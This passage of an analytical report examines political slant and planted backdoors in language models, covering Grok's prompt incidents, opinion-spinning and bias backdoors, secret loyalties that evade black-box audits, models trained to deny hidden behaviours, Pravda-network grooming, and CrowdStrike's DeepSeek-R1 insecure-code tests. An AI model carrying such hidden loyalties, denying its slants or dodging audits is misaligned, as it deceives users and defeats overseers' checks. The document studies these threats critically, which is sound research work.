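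There is a reasonable case for putting everything in one report, because an agency makes a single decision about whether to use a model, and a government with power over the developer could in principle exploit either weakness. A slant may also affect security directly. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) describes tests in which politically sensitive words made DeepSeek's code less safe.

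Findings of censorship and hijacking need different evidence and different remedies. A company can reduce the risk of hijacking by limiting what an agent may do, but those limits don't change what the agent says about Xinjiang. CAISI's test is also designed to look only for the CCP's narratives, so it can't detect an American model that repeats Washington's. A reader who sees censorship and hijacking reported together may take the censorship as evidence of a backdoor. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that officials fear hidden backdoors in Chinese models but that nobody has established with solid evidence that they exist.

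It is also unclear how far such a slant spreads to models that other companies build. Albergotti describes a study by the US company CTGT, which trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a prompt about China with a similar one that didn't mention it. The original reported no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, whereas the new model described "internment-type facilities". Yet *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official guidance. CTGT studied only one pair of models and designed the new one for financial work, so the training examples may have contained little politics. Whether a slant carries over probably depends on which answers the second developer uses for training.

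### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk's company xAI describes its chatbot Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and "politically neutral", according to *Corporate Loyalty* (2026). In 2025, changes to Grok's instructions twice drew attention to who controls its answers.

In May, Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing Grok's prompts. In July, the published prompt included a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. xAI deleted the line, apologised, and blamed an update to the software and instructions around the model rather than the model itself.

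If xAI's account is right, the May episode was closer to tampering than to an owner's decision, because the person who edited the prompt had no permission. If Musk had ordered the same edit, the answers would have been the same, but the company would have been within its rights, whatever users thought of the answers. A developer can also intend a slant without intending its effects. xAI itself chose the July line, but hardly anyone thinks the company wanted its product to praise Hitler.

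In November Grok's answers rated Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus. Musk blamed users for manipulating Grok with their prompts. Uren finds the episode funny but wonders how far anyone can trust Grok's answers on subjects that affect Musk's interests. *Corporate Loyalty* reports that some AI systems play down controversies about their creators, so the concern isn't limited to one company.

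Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test, which compares how a model treats opposing political positions. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still flatter its owner, so the score doesn't rule out that bias in Grok 4.

### Does disclosure make a slant acceptable?

The US order comes close to accepting a slant as long as it is disclosed. It directs the budget office to let vendors meet the requirement to be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. A company could then sell the government a model with a declared point of view, as long as the model was also accurate. Under this approach, officials don't have to decide which opinions are correct, and a buyer who knows about a slant can allow for it or choose another product.

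However, developers can only disclose slants they know about. For unplanned slants, the most they can do is test honestly and share the results, including unflattering ones.

The information can also fail to reach the people who need it. *Guided Intelligence* warns that Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives through chatbots built on Chinese models without knowing where those models came from, and regards this as a gap in the AI Act. Even if the model's developer disclosed everything to the company that built the chatbot, someone reading a news summary from that chatbot would not have that information.

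A warning also doesn't undo the harm. Fisher and colleagues note that biased content remains risky even when it is labeled. An employer that announced its hiring model's preference for men would still be discriminating against women, and applicants couldn't opt out. Grok's prompt was public in July 2025, which helped outsiders identify the line that xAI then removed, but this didn't help the people Grok had already insulted.

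Disclosure removes the deception that a slanted model would otherwise share with malware, but only if the disclosure is specific. With a notice such as "This model does not discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, because Chinese law restricts the subject", users know when to look elsewhere.

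## Planted slant: when the hidden payload is an opinion

A notice like that can come only from somebody who knows about the slant and is willing to admit it. Suppose two chatbots speak badly of the same carmaker. The first learned this from thousands of angry reviews in its training text, while the second was trained to do it by an engineer paid by a rival carmaker. Only the second has a planted slant, although a customer might find no difference between their answers.

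A slant can be deliberate without being planted. A church that trains a chatbot to answer from its own doctrine, and tells users so, discloses both the slant and whose views it serves. Someone who plants a slant hides at least one of these. The slant may affect every answer, or it may appear only when a certain name or subject comes up, in which case it is also a backdoor whose payload is an opinion.

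### Spinning a summary

Early backdoors made a model give a wrong answer, such as a wrong label for a picture, so a tester who knew the right answer could catch them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, pointed out that many tasks have no single right answer. A news article, for example, can have several good summaries. An attacker can therefore train a model to favour the ones that suit the attacker, and to do so only when the article mentions a certain name.

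They called this "spinning" a model. The output must be accurate by the usual measures and also have the quality the attacker wants, such as a positive tone. Spinning can't work on a task with only one correct answer, because any change would be an error.

One test article was about Livingston, a Scottish town with a mining past. The unmodified model's summary described the town's mining communities, the positively slanted one described strong optimism about the town's future, and the negatively slanted one described residents' disappointment at a lack of progress. The usual accuracy score, which counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person, was 32.1 for the unmodified summary, 37.3 for the positive one and 35.7 for the negative one. A buyer who relied on that score would have preferred either slanted summary to the unmodified one. The score doesn't measure truth, and the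 positive summary scored highest even though it put the town on the wrong river.

The Livingston case was unusually favorable to the attacker, but the average results were not much worse for the attacker. When the trigger name appeared, the share of summaries that a separate program classified as positive rose from 41.2% to 65.3%, while the accuracy score fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. Without the name, 40.3% were positive, almost the same as before.

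Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also proposed a defence that needs only the model's outputs. The tester lists names that somebody might want to promote or smear, and checks whether the model treats texts containing any of them differently. This is practical for well-known politicians and companies, but it fails if the targeted name isn't on the list.

### A developer who plants a slant

Most research on backdoors assumes that an outsider attacks the developer. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, from a team at the University of Waterloo, assumes that the developer is the attacker and the users are the victims. In its scenario, someone with an ideological aim takes an open model, trains a slant into it and shares it on a platform such as Hugging Face. An outsider has to keep the number of poisoned examples low to escape notice, but this attacker controls the training and can poison all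 the data.

The team ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on a small model from Meta's Llama 2 series, with slants about abortion, OpenAI and Joe Biden. Some of the backdoors reacted to particular words. Others reacted to the meaning of a question, so that any question about Biden would set them off. Another AI model scored the answers for negativity on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the average scores for the negative slants, before and after two defences called CROW and CleanGen:

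| Backdoor | No defence | After CROW | After CleanGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.13 | | |
| Word-based, two methods | 0.17–0.22 | 0.14–0.19 | 0.13–0.14 |
| Meaning-based, weakest method | 0.21 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.14 |
| Meaning-based, middle method | 0.26–0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13–0.14 |
| Meaning-based, strongest method | 0.37–0.48 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.13–0.14 |

The strongest method made the answers about three to four times as negative as before. It didn't lower the model's score on a standard multiple-choice exam, which stayed at 46%.

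The team concludes that meaning-based triggers generally work better for negative slants. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the strongest method also used training text from a more capable model, and the weakest meaning-based method did no better than the word-based ones. The quality of the training text may matter as much as the kind of trigger.

Training the model toward a positive slant had very little effect. The best average result for any topic was a drop in the negativity score from 0.13 to 0.10. The unmodified model already wrote favorably about all three topics, so there was little negativity to remove. It also assigned a higher probability to the negative training texts than to the positive ones, which would make the negative slant easier to learn.

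CROW retrains the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer. It left the strongest slant almost intact and lowered average exam scores to between 29% and 40% in the models with negative slants. With some of the positive slants, the model ended up more negative than it was before the tampering. CleanGen runs a trusted model alongside the suspect one and replaces words to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability than the trusted one does. It removed nearly all of the slant with little loss of ability, but it doubles the computation required. It also depends on having a trusted model, and the experiment used the original from before the tampering, which a real buyer may not have.

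Anyone who asks about Biden gets the slanted answer, but users can't tell that somebody planted the slant. The researchers could measure its effect because they had the original model for comparison. Without that comparison, a score of 0.48 could just as well have come from a model that had learned from hostile news coverage.

### Secret loyalties

An attacker can make a model help a politician without choosing its opinions in advance. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes models that advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a government, a company or an executive at an AI company.

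Definitions differ on whether somebody must have intended the loyalty. The paper's abstract doesn't mention intent, but its authors' summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, requires that somebody "intentionally caused" the loyalty. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* also excludes accidental loyalties, as well as visible ones.

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its own origins. If a secret loyalty doesn't have to be intended, Grok 4 had one until people noticed it, but requiring intent would mean that it had one only if xAI's explanation was false.

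Loyalties can be narrow or broad. A narrow one might wait for a password and then perform one fixed action. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* concentrates on broad ones, in which the attacker sets only a goal and the model works out what would serve the principal. Testers then have no fixed trigger to look for, but they can list plausible principals. Only a limited number of actors have the means and motive, whereas a trigger could be almost anything.

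In their research agenda, Kwon and colleagues treat secret loyalties as a security problem because the ordinary checks on companies depend on disclosure. If a developer publishes a guideline that its model should favour the company, customers and governments can respond, but they can't respond to a loyalty they don't know about. They add that armed forces use AI models on classified networks and that models increasingly help build their successors. They ask developers to protect the training process as they would any other security target, and to give nobody, including executives, unchecked access to it. *AI Integrity* (2026) likewise treats backdoors and secret loyalties together as threats to national security.

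This argument depends on what the model can affect. It is strong for an agent that reviews military software and much weaker for a chatbot that writes flattering profiles of one minister.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with narrow loyalties. They trained three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help one politician. The models were trained to do this only if the user already held extreme views that pointed that way. The payload is only text, but encouraging such acts goes well beyond stating an opinion. The models encouraged them in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition, in at most 2.5% of those that didn't, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

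They then tested whether auditors could discover the loyalty by questioning the models. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name found nothing with any of five methods, even when they knew what activated the loyalty. Auditors who knew the name and asked about it directly uncovered the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each of three datasets, which were 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% poisoned. Of the conversations the monitor rated most suspicious, 5 of 7, 3 of 5 and 1 of 3 were poisoned. These counts are tiny, but finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. Most people who download a model, however, never see its training data.

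The failed audits are less alarming than they sound, because part of the trouble was that the loyal behaviour seldom appeared. Even when an automated auditor knew everything about the loyalty, the three main models showed it in only 40% to 50% of runs. In the same test, the smallest unmodified model, which had no loyalty training, gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of runs. An auditor who tested only that model might have accused an innocent developer. Lamerton and Roger therefore recommend comparing how a model treats the suspected principal with how it treats similar people.

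Their results also suggest that a loyalty is harder to plant than a simple backdoor. A backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 to work 70% of the time. In the discussion under *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, one reader argued that planting a loyalty should be easy, because a model already has information about who a government is, what it wants and how a secret supporter would behave. The author replied that having this information is different from being disposed to act on it. The experiment supports the author's reply, though a more skilful attacker might need fewer examples.

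### The Pravda network

Some people try to influence models without access to a developer's computers. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people seem to read them. The news site The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

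In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten chatbots tested on 15 false stories from the network repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. That April they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of these used the site to support a false claim.

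Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream media hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which there is little reliable information. They argue that if grooming had worked, the Pravda sites would also have turned up in answers to broader questions.

They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. Their most serious objection is that NewsGuard counted answers that identified a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it as true, even though a reader would want a chatbot to debunk a false story.

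The 5% figure is the better estimate of how often these chatbots endorsed the claims, since the team explained its coding and published its materials. Ordinary users would probably see such answers less often, because ten of the 13 questions were deliberately specific. But the study is small, and Gemini's rate was 13.5%.

The study also shows little about what the network's operators want. Someone trying to influence chatbots would have good reason to fill these voids. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes how disinformation can exploit them, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research that hostile states may be targeting them. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out deliberate targeting, but they doubt it because the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Still, the two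 explanations are compatible, since a lack of good sources may let through propaganda that was written to influence chatbots.

It is also unclear whether any of the claims had reached the models' weights. The four chatbots could search the web, so they may have found the Pravda pages while answering. A developer could fix that by blocking the sites, without retraining the model.

### When the developer is innocent

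If some of the network's claims did reach a chatbot's weights, the network would have planted a slant and deceived the developer, among others. "Malicious" would then describe whoever ran the network, but it would be a misleading warning about the model. A chatbot that occasionally repeats a false story about a laboratory in Ukraine is safe to run, even if it is unreliable on that subject. The warning would suit an agent that had learned from poisoned web pages to steal passwords, because that agent would be dangerous to run even if its developer was innocent.

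A hostile source is also too broad a test. Any large collection of web text contains some state propaganda, most of it written for human readers. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) describes how companies try to influence chatbots by embedding promotion in reviews, forums and reference-style pages, which chatbots then retrieve as evidence. If text written to influence a model were enough to make the model malicious, marketing alone would make a great many chatbots malicious.

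A developer is no longer innocent if it has been shown the tainted pages and chooses to leave their effects in place. It is harder to say how much a developer should do before then. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a model that favoured the United Kingdom wrote training text for other models. The researchers filtered out every explicit reference to the country, but the models trained on the text still became pro-British. Even a filter designed with knowledge of how the attack worked didn't prevent it. A developer could therefore screen its data carefully and still release a model with a planted slant.

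### Testing concealment on a shopping assistant

Concealment is a more promising test than the source of a slant. The maker of a shopping assistant could train it to prefer one company's kettles, then disclose this on the screen, say nothing about it, or train the assistant to deny it when a shopper asks. The assistant would make the same recommendations in all three cases.

An assistant that discloses its sponsorship is an advertisement, and a shopper who knows that can correct for it. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short request from the user removed the lean toward sponsored options in all twelve models tested. But disclosure doesn't weaken the sales talk itself. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), assistants meant to promote certain books used superlatives and emotional language for those books 96 percentage points more often than for others, and the gap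 was almost the same when they disclosed the sponsorship. Some even presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Without disclosure, the shopper mistakes an advertisement for advice. US Federal Trade Commission guidance calls for disclosure when a business relationship could affect how consumers interpret a recommendation. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that such rules assume people can see the advertisement, whereas a chatbot can work the promotion into its ordinary answers. It proposes that users should be able to distinguish sponsored influence from the rest of an answer. By that standard, an assistant that doesn't disclose the sponsorship is deceptive, even if each of its recommendations is defensible by itself.

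This verdict assumes that the maker knows about the preference, but models can also serve an interest that nobody trained them to serve. In one trial from *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a model had to advise a company whose chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company closed a research programme. Models in the study sometimes openly cited such a bonus as a business reason. *Loyalty Capture* distinguishes this from recognising a conflict of interest and hiding it.

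If a model denies its slant because its maker trained it to, the denial is strong evidence against the maker. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards self-promotion or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The models often admitted their behaviour when asked, so the team had to train them separately not to. A company that did this to its shopping assistant would have taken an extra step just to mislead people who asked, and could hardly claim that it hadn't known about the slant.

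An outsider sees only the denial, however, and it can have innocent explanations. A model can't look up how its maker trained it, so it may deny a preference because assistants usually claim to be impartial. *Value Leakage* (2026) tests models on questions where their own maker has an interest in the answer. It distinguishes models that admit the influence from those that only mention the conflict of interest and those that say they will set it aside. A model could say this and still be influenced, without anyone having trained it to deceive.

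Concealment is therefore a good test if it means that someone who knew about the slant hid it, but a poor one if it means only that the model didn't mention the slant or denied having it. The test also measures deception rather than danger. A model that secretly favors one brand of kettle does less damage than an openly advertised tool for breaking into computers.

Training a model to deny a behaviour doesn't always hide it, either. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator chat with their models, and it identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs, or 58.0% with the best additional tool. The investigator reliably caught the self-promoting models because their bias appeared in ordinary answers, even though they rarely admitted it. Someone who suspects the shopping assistant can test it by asking for a few hundred kettle recommendations and counting the brands.

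## The DeepSeek-R1 coding tests: a political slant that weakens security

Counting outputs can also expose a bias in the code a model writes. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure programs more often when the customer was someone the Chinese government dislikes. Such a bias can do more than misinform a reader, as a one-sided answer about Tibet does. An insecure program for a Tibetan bank could let a stranger into its customers' accounts.

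### What CrowdStrike tested

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt described R1 as a helpful assistant that generates code. The team varied only the end of that sentence, adding a type of customer (such as a financial institution), a place or group (such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs), both, or neither. The additions were irrelevant to the tasks, so an unbiased model should have written equally secure code every time.

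The team ran each of 50 tasks five times with each of 121 wordings, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. The team ran the model from weights that anyone can download, so filters in DeepSeek's app can't explain the results.

Another AI model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, a person scored 85 randomly chosen answers on the same scale. The judge was right about whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of them.

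19% of R1's answers were vulnerable when nothing was added to the prompt. The figure was 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for a Tibet-based industrial control system (software that runs machinery, for example in a power station). CrowdStrike also found that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

Bushell-Embling (2025) reports in *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* that the baseline rate of vulnerable code was 16% for a Western reasoning model with 120 billion weights and 51% for an older Western model with 70 billion. A company in Tibet that switched from R1 to the older model to avoid the bias would probably have gotten vulnerable code more often.

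In one CrowdStrike example, R1 wrote a secure program to handle PayPal notifications, but when the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly into the code, which wasn't even valid in the programming language. It still described the program as following "PayPal's best practices". In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community, using a prompt that combined several words already known to make R1's code less secure. The site CrowdStrike describes had a sign-up form and an administrator's page but no working login check, so anyone could see the users' data. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35% of the sites stored passwords insecurely. Websites for a football fan club had milder flaws.

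### How much the 27.2% can support

The rise from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms (8.2/19). CrowdStrike rounds this up to "almost 50%", and Bushell-Embling reports it as over 50%.

Each wording produced 250 answers (50 × 5), so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, 19% is 47 or 48, and the whole difference is about 20 programs. Treating the answers as independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is

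√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.0375, or 3.75 points.

The gap is therefore about 2.2 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. That would be moderately good evidence if CrowdStrike had tested only this wording, but it compared about 120 wordings with the baseline. Even if none of them had any effect, we would expect three or four to differ by this much. The Tibet figure would have to be about 32% to be statistically significant after the usual correction for 120 comparisons.

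The calculation is rough because the answers aren't independent. The same 50 tasks appear under every wording, and some are harder to do securely than others. Comparing the wordings task by task would remove some of the variation caused by task difficulty and could strengthen the result. CrowdStrike reports "statistically significant deviations" for several wordings but doesn't name the test it used or publish a rate for each wording.

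Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter for Lawfare, suspects that CrowdStrike cherry-picked its result. CrowdStrike gives a rate for only one very specific politically sensitive wording, and Uren assumes that the others were less bad. If so, 27.2% probably overstates the typical effect, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be high partly by luck.

The Washington Post published other figures from CrowdStrike's tests that September, and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* reproduces them. Both accounts give the same refusal rate for Falun Gong, so they probably describe the same run.

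| Customer in the request to R1 | Vulnerable answers |
| --- | --- |
| None named | 19% |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% |
| Industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% |

Nearly half of the rise appears without any mention of Tibet. The fairer comparison is between the two control systems, where adding Tibet raises the rate by 4.4 points, from 57 vulnerable answers to 68. That difference is only 1.1 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

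This weakens the Tibet example but not necessarily the general finding. CrowdStrike's list contains 13 named organisations, 11 general types of customer and eight places or groups. These produce exactly 121 wordings if the team used each named organisation alone and paired the customer types with the places or groups, with "none" as an option in both lists (13 + 12 × 9). Tibet would then appear in 12 wordings, with 3,000 answers between them. In a sample that size, a rise of three points would be nearly three standard errors. CrowdStrike may therefore have good evidence that mentioning Tibet has a small effect.

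Random errors by the AI judge are unlikely to have created the gap. Suppose the judge mislabelled 9% of the secure answers and 9% of the vulnerable ones. The measured rates of 19% and 27.2% would then correspond to true rates of about 12% and 22%, a larger gap. A judge that was stricter with code mentioning Uyghurs would be a bigger problem, and 85 hand-scored answers, fewer than one per wording, are too few to rule that out.

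### A refusal that became a "kill switch"

The refusals are much stronger evidence. R1 refused 45% of the coding requests for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always fulfilled them. That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. In that thinking, it sometimes described Falun Gong as a sensitive group, chose to focus on the technical task and wrote a detailed plan, often with pieces of code. Then it replied only that it couldn't assist. Because no outside filter was running, CrowdStrike concluded that the behaviour must come from the weights, and called it an "intrinsic kill switch".

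The conclusion is sound, but the name "kill switch" is misleading. A kill switch normally lets somebody shut a machine down, often from a distance. Nobody operates this one. It is a late refusal of a single request, and the user can see it.

CrowdStrike was more careful about the insecure code. It said it lacked the information to determine the cause, and that it "seems unlikely" that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to write insecure code. It also stressed that the words make flaws more likely on average but don't produce them every time.

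The coverage dropped much of this caution. In *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, called on Congress to ban Chinese models from government devices and critical infrastructure. FDD wrote that the researchers had discovered that R1 added the vulnerabilities only after it finished reasoning, but CrowdStrike had described that pattern for the refusals, not for the flawed code.

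VentureBeat wrote of DeepSeek, "It built it. It shipped it. It said nothing." VentureBeat also reported that the security flaws disappeared when the request had a neutral setting, although CrowdStrike had found some in the football websites too. The term "kill switch" appeared in the headline of Fu (2025), *DeepSeek Has 'Kill Switch' to Shut Down Topics That Beijing Wants Censored*. Fu writes for The Epoch Times, a newspaper with close ties to Falun Gong, but her article includes CrowdStrike's suggestion that the model learned negative associations. DeepSeek did not respond to her request for comment.

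### Emergent misalignment as an explanation

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. In the original experiment, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

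The flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause this. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model stayed well behaved elsewhere. In another version, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and its other bad behaviour also appeared mainly with the trigger.

Later experiments found the effect in more settings. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They also saw the effect in a model with only half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI (2025) traced it partly to a pattern inside the model that resembles a villainous character, and found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it.

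Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code, and the models began to express bad opinions. CrowdStrike suggests that the reverse happened with R1. DeepSeek may have trained it to follow the party line, as Chinese content rules encourage, and so taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative. R1 would then behave negatively when those words appear, which in a programming task means writing worse code.

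This is possible, but "a bad association" would be a simpler name for it. In the original experiment the bad behaviour spread to unrelated subjects, whereas R1's code is about as secure as a good Western model's when the prompt contains no sensitive words. The version of the experiment with a trigger is closer to R1's case, but it used a model trained on deliberately insecure code, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek did the same.

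The Islamic State result fits the association theory best. Its 42.1% can't be a share of 250 answers, so CrowdStrike probably left out refusals. If R1 refused these requests at its overall rate for the group, 61%, about 98 programs remained. The gap from the ordinary control system would then be roughly 3.4 standard errors, which is much stronger evidence than the Tibet result. A model could associate the Islamic State with something bad without any loyalty to Beijing, since governments almost everywhere condemn the group.

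CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers and other experts gave the Washington Post two other explanations. DeepSeek might be sabotaging the code on government orders, or its training data might contain poorer code from places such as Tibet and Xinjiang. A reader on Slashdot suggested a fourth possibility, that any irrelevant detail distracts a reasoning model. CrowdStrike could test this with its existing data by comparing prompts that mention Tibet with prompts that contain equally irrelevant but harmless phrases, such as "for a healthcare provider".

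Nobody appears to have published a test of whether emergent misalignment explains R1's insecure code. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes the nearest test, which used a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Hirundo, a company that sells modified models, asked Qwen3-Coder to build a web service for storing users' secrets, 190 times for each of the main customers, and then attacked the finished services. This is a better measure than a judge's opinion, because a successful attack proves that the flaw is real.

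Services for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. Services for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to let users read each other's secrets. Hirundo then altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared.

Hirundo takes this as proof that the political training was responsible. It is some evidence for that, but the alteration may have made the model less sensitive to customers' identities in general, or may have removed a deliberately planted behaviour. All the attempts also used the same task. If half of the Chinese contractor's services were hackable, a 19% relative increase with 190 attempts each would be about 1.9 standard errors.

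### A failed replication and newer models

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the researcher gersonkroiz and a colleague, Aditya Singh, tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result in four ways.

1. They gave R1 20 tasks, five times each, with two of CrowdStrike's sensitive phrases and a control, and had an AI judge score the code from 1 to 5.

2. They replaced the scores with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws.

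3. They tested whether the phrases made R1 worse at programming in general.

4. They used 282 samples from an existing security test, which looks for flaws with an ordinary program instead of an AI judge.

They saw no noticeable difference in any of these. On some of the programming problems, R1 refused only after they described the customer as affiliated with a Falun Gong terrorist group, which is hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's 45% refusal rate.

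The first attempt was too small to be decisive. With 100 answers per phrase, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would reach the usual standard of significance less than a third of the time. In one of the experiments, 85% of the answers were vulnerable at baseline, which left little room for a rise. The gap between 85% and CrowdStrike's 19% probably reflects different tasks and different standards for calling code vulnerable. The fourth attempt was larger and is stronger evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. gersonkroiz points out that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that neither replicator had a background in security, so the fault may lie with the replication. CrowdStrike could help by publishing its tasks, its instructions to the judge and the results for each wording.

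In May 2026, the US government contractor Booz Allen tested newer models, four Chinese ones and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for *What's in America's Code?* (2026). The test mainly compared code written for an unnamed customer with code written for a US government agency. The table also shows how often each model refused US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China.

| Model | Refusals | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency |
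| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder | 54% | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80% | +20% or less |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8% | +20% or less |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | −18% |

A developer can evidently restrict a model's politics without making its code for the US government less safe. If political training automatically weakened code, the models that refuse most should show the largest increases in vulnerabilities. But MiniMax refused far more often than Qwen3-Coder and had a much smaller increase, and Kimi refused a third of the sensitive tasks and had no increase. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* adds that Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score, below the American model's.

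The test doesn't establish whether DeepSeek has fixed the behaviour that CrowdStrike reported. Booz Allen included Tibet, Falun Gong and Uyghur wordings, but published the change in vulnerability only for the US agency. It scored 1,016 of the 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 wordings, that would be seven or eight answers per combination. Booz Allen also states that, in a set of paired requests, the Chinese models refused every China-related task but accepted the Russian equivalents, although its chart puts V4-Pro's refusal rate at 8%.

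Booz Allen recommends blocking Chinese models from US government work, and Help Net Security notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services. But the firm found no backdoors in the code and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally.

The security of a model's code can also differ between customers where nobody suspects politics. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B by giving it descriptions of users from different demographic groups. A security scanner flagged between 34 and 71 problems per group, compared with 48 for a neutral user, and the paper found no systematic pattern. If it had reported only the group with 71 problems, readers might have concluded that the model was sabotaging that group.

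### The five questions

If CrowdStrike is right, R1 gives some customers less secure code. The people at risk include the developer who asked for it and everyone who later trusts the program with a password. But the extra flaws are ordinary mistakes, such as a missing login check. They don't send anything to an attacker or create a backdoor that only one party can use, and nobody has reported a break-in caused by them at a real Tibetan or Uyghur organisation. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the flawed code as a harm that has already occurred. But CrowdStrike's customers were imaginary, so its tests demonstrated only a risk.

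R1's behaviour depends on a condition that users didn't know about, but it would make a very poor backdoor. Its code is flawed in 27.2% of answers with the Tibet wording and has the same kind of flaw in 19% of answers without it, so about 70% of the flaws in the Tibet answers would probably have been there anyway. The backdoors that researchers plant usually work far more reliably and have little effect without their trigger. R1's behaviour looks more like the accidental weaknesses that Tao and colleagues found in models from trusted sources.

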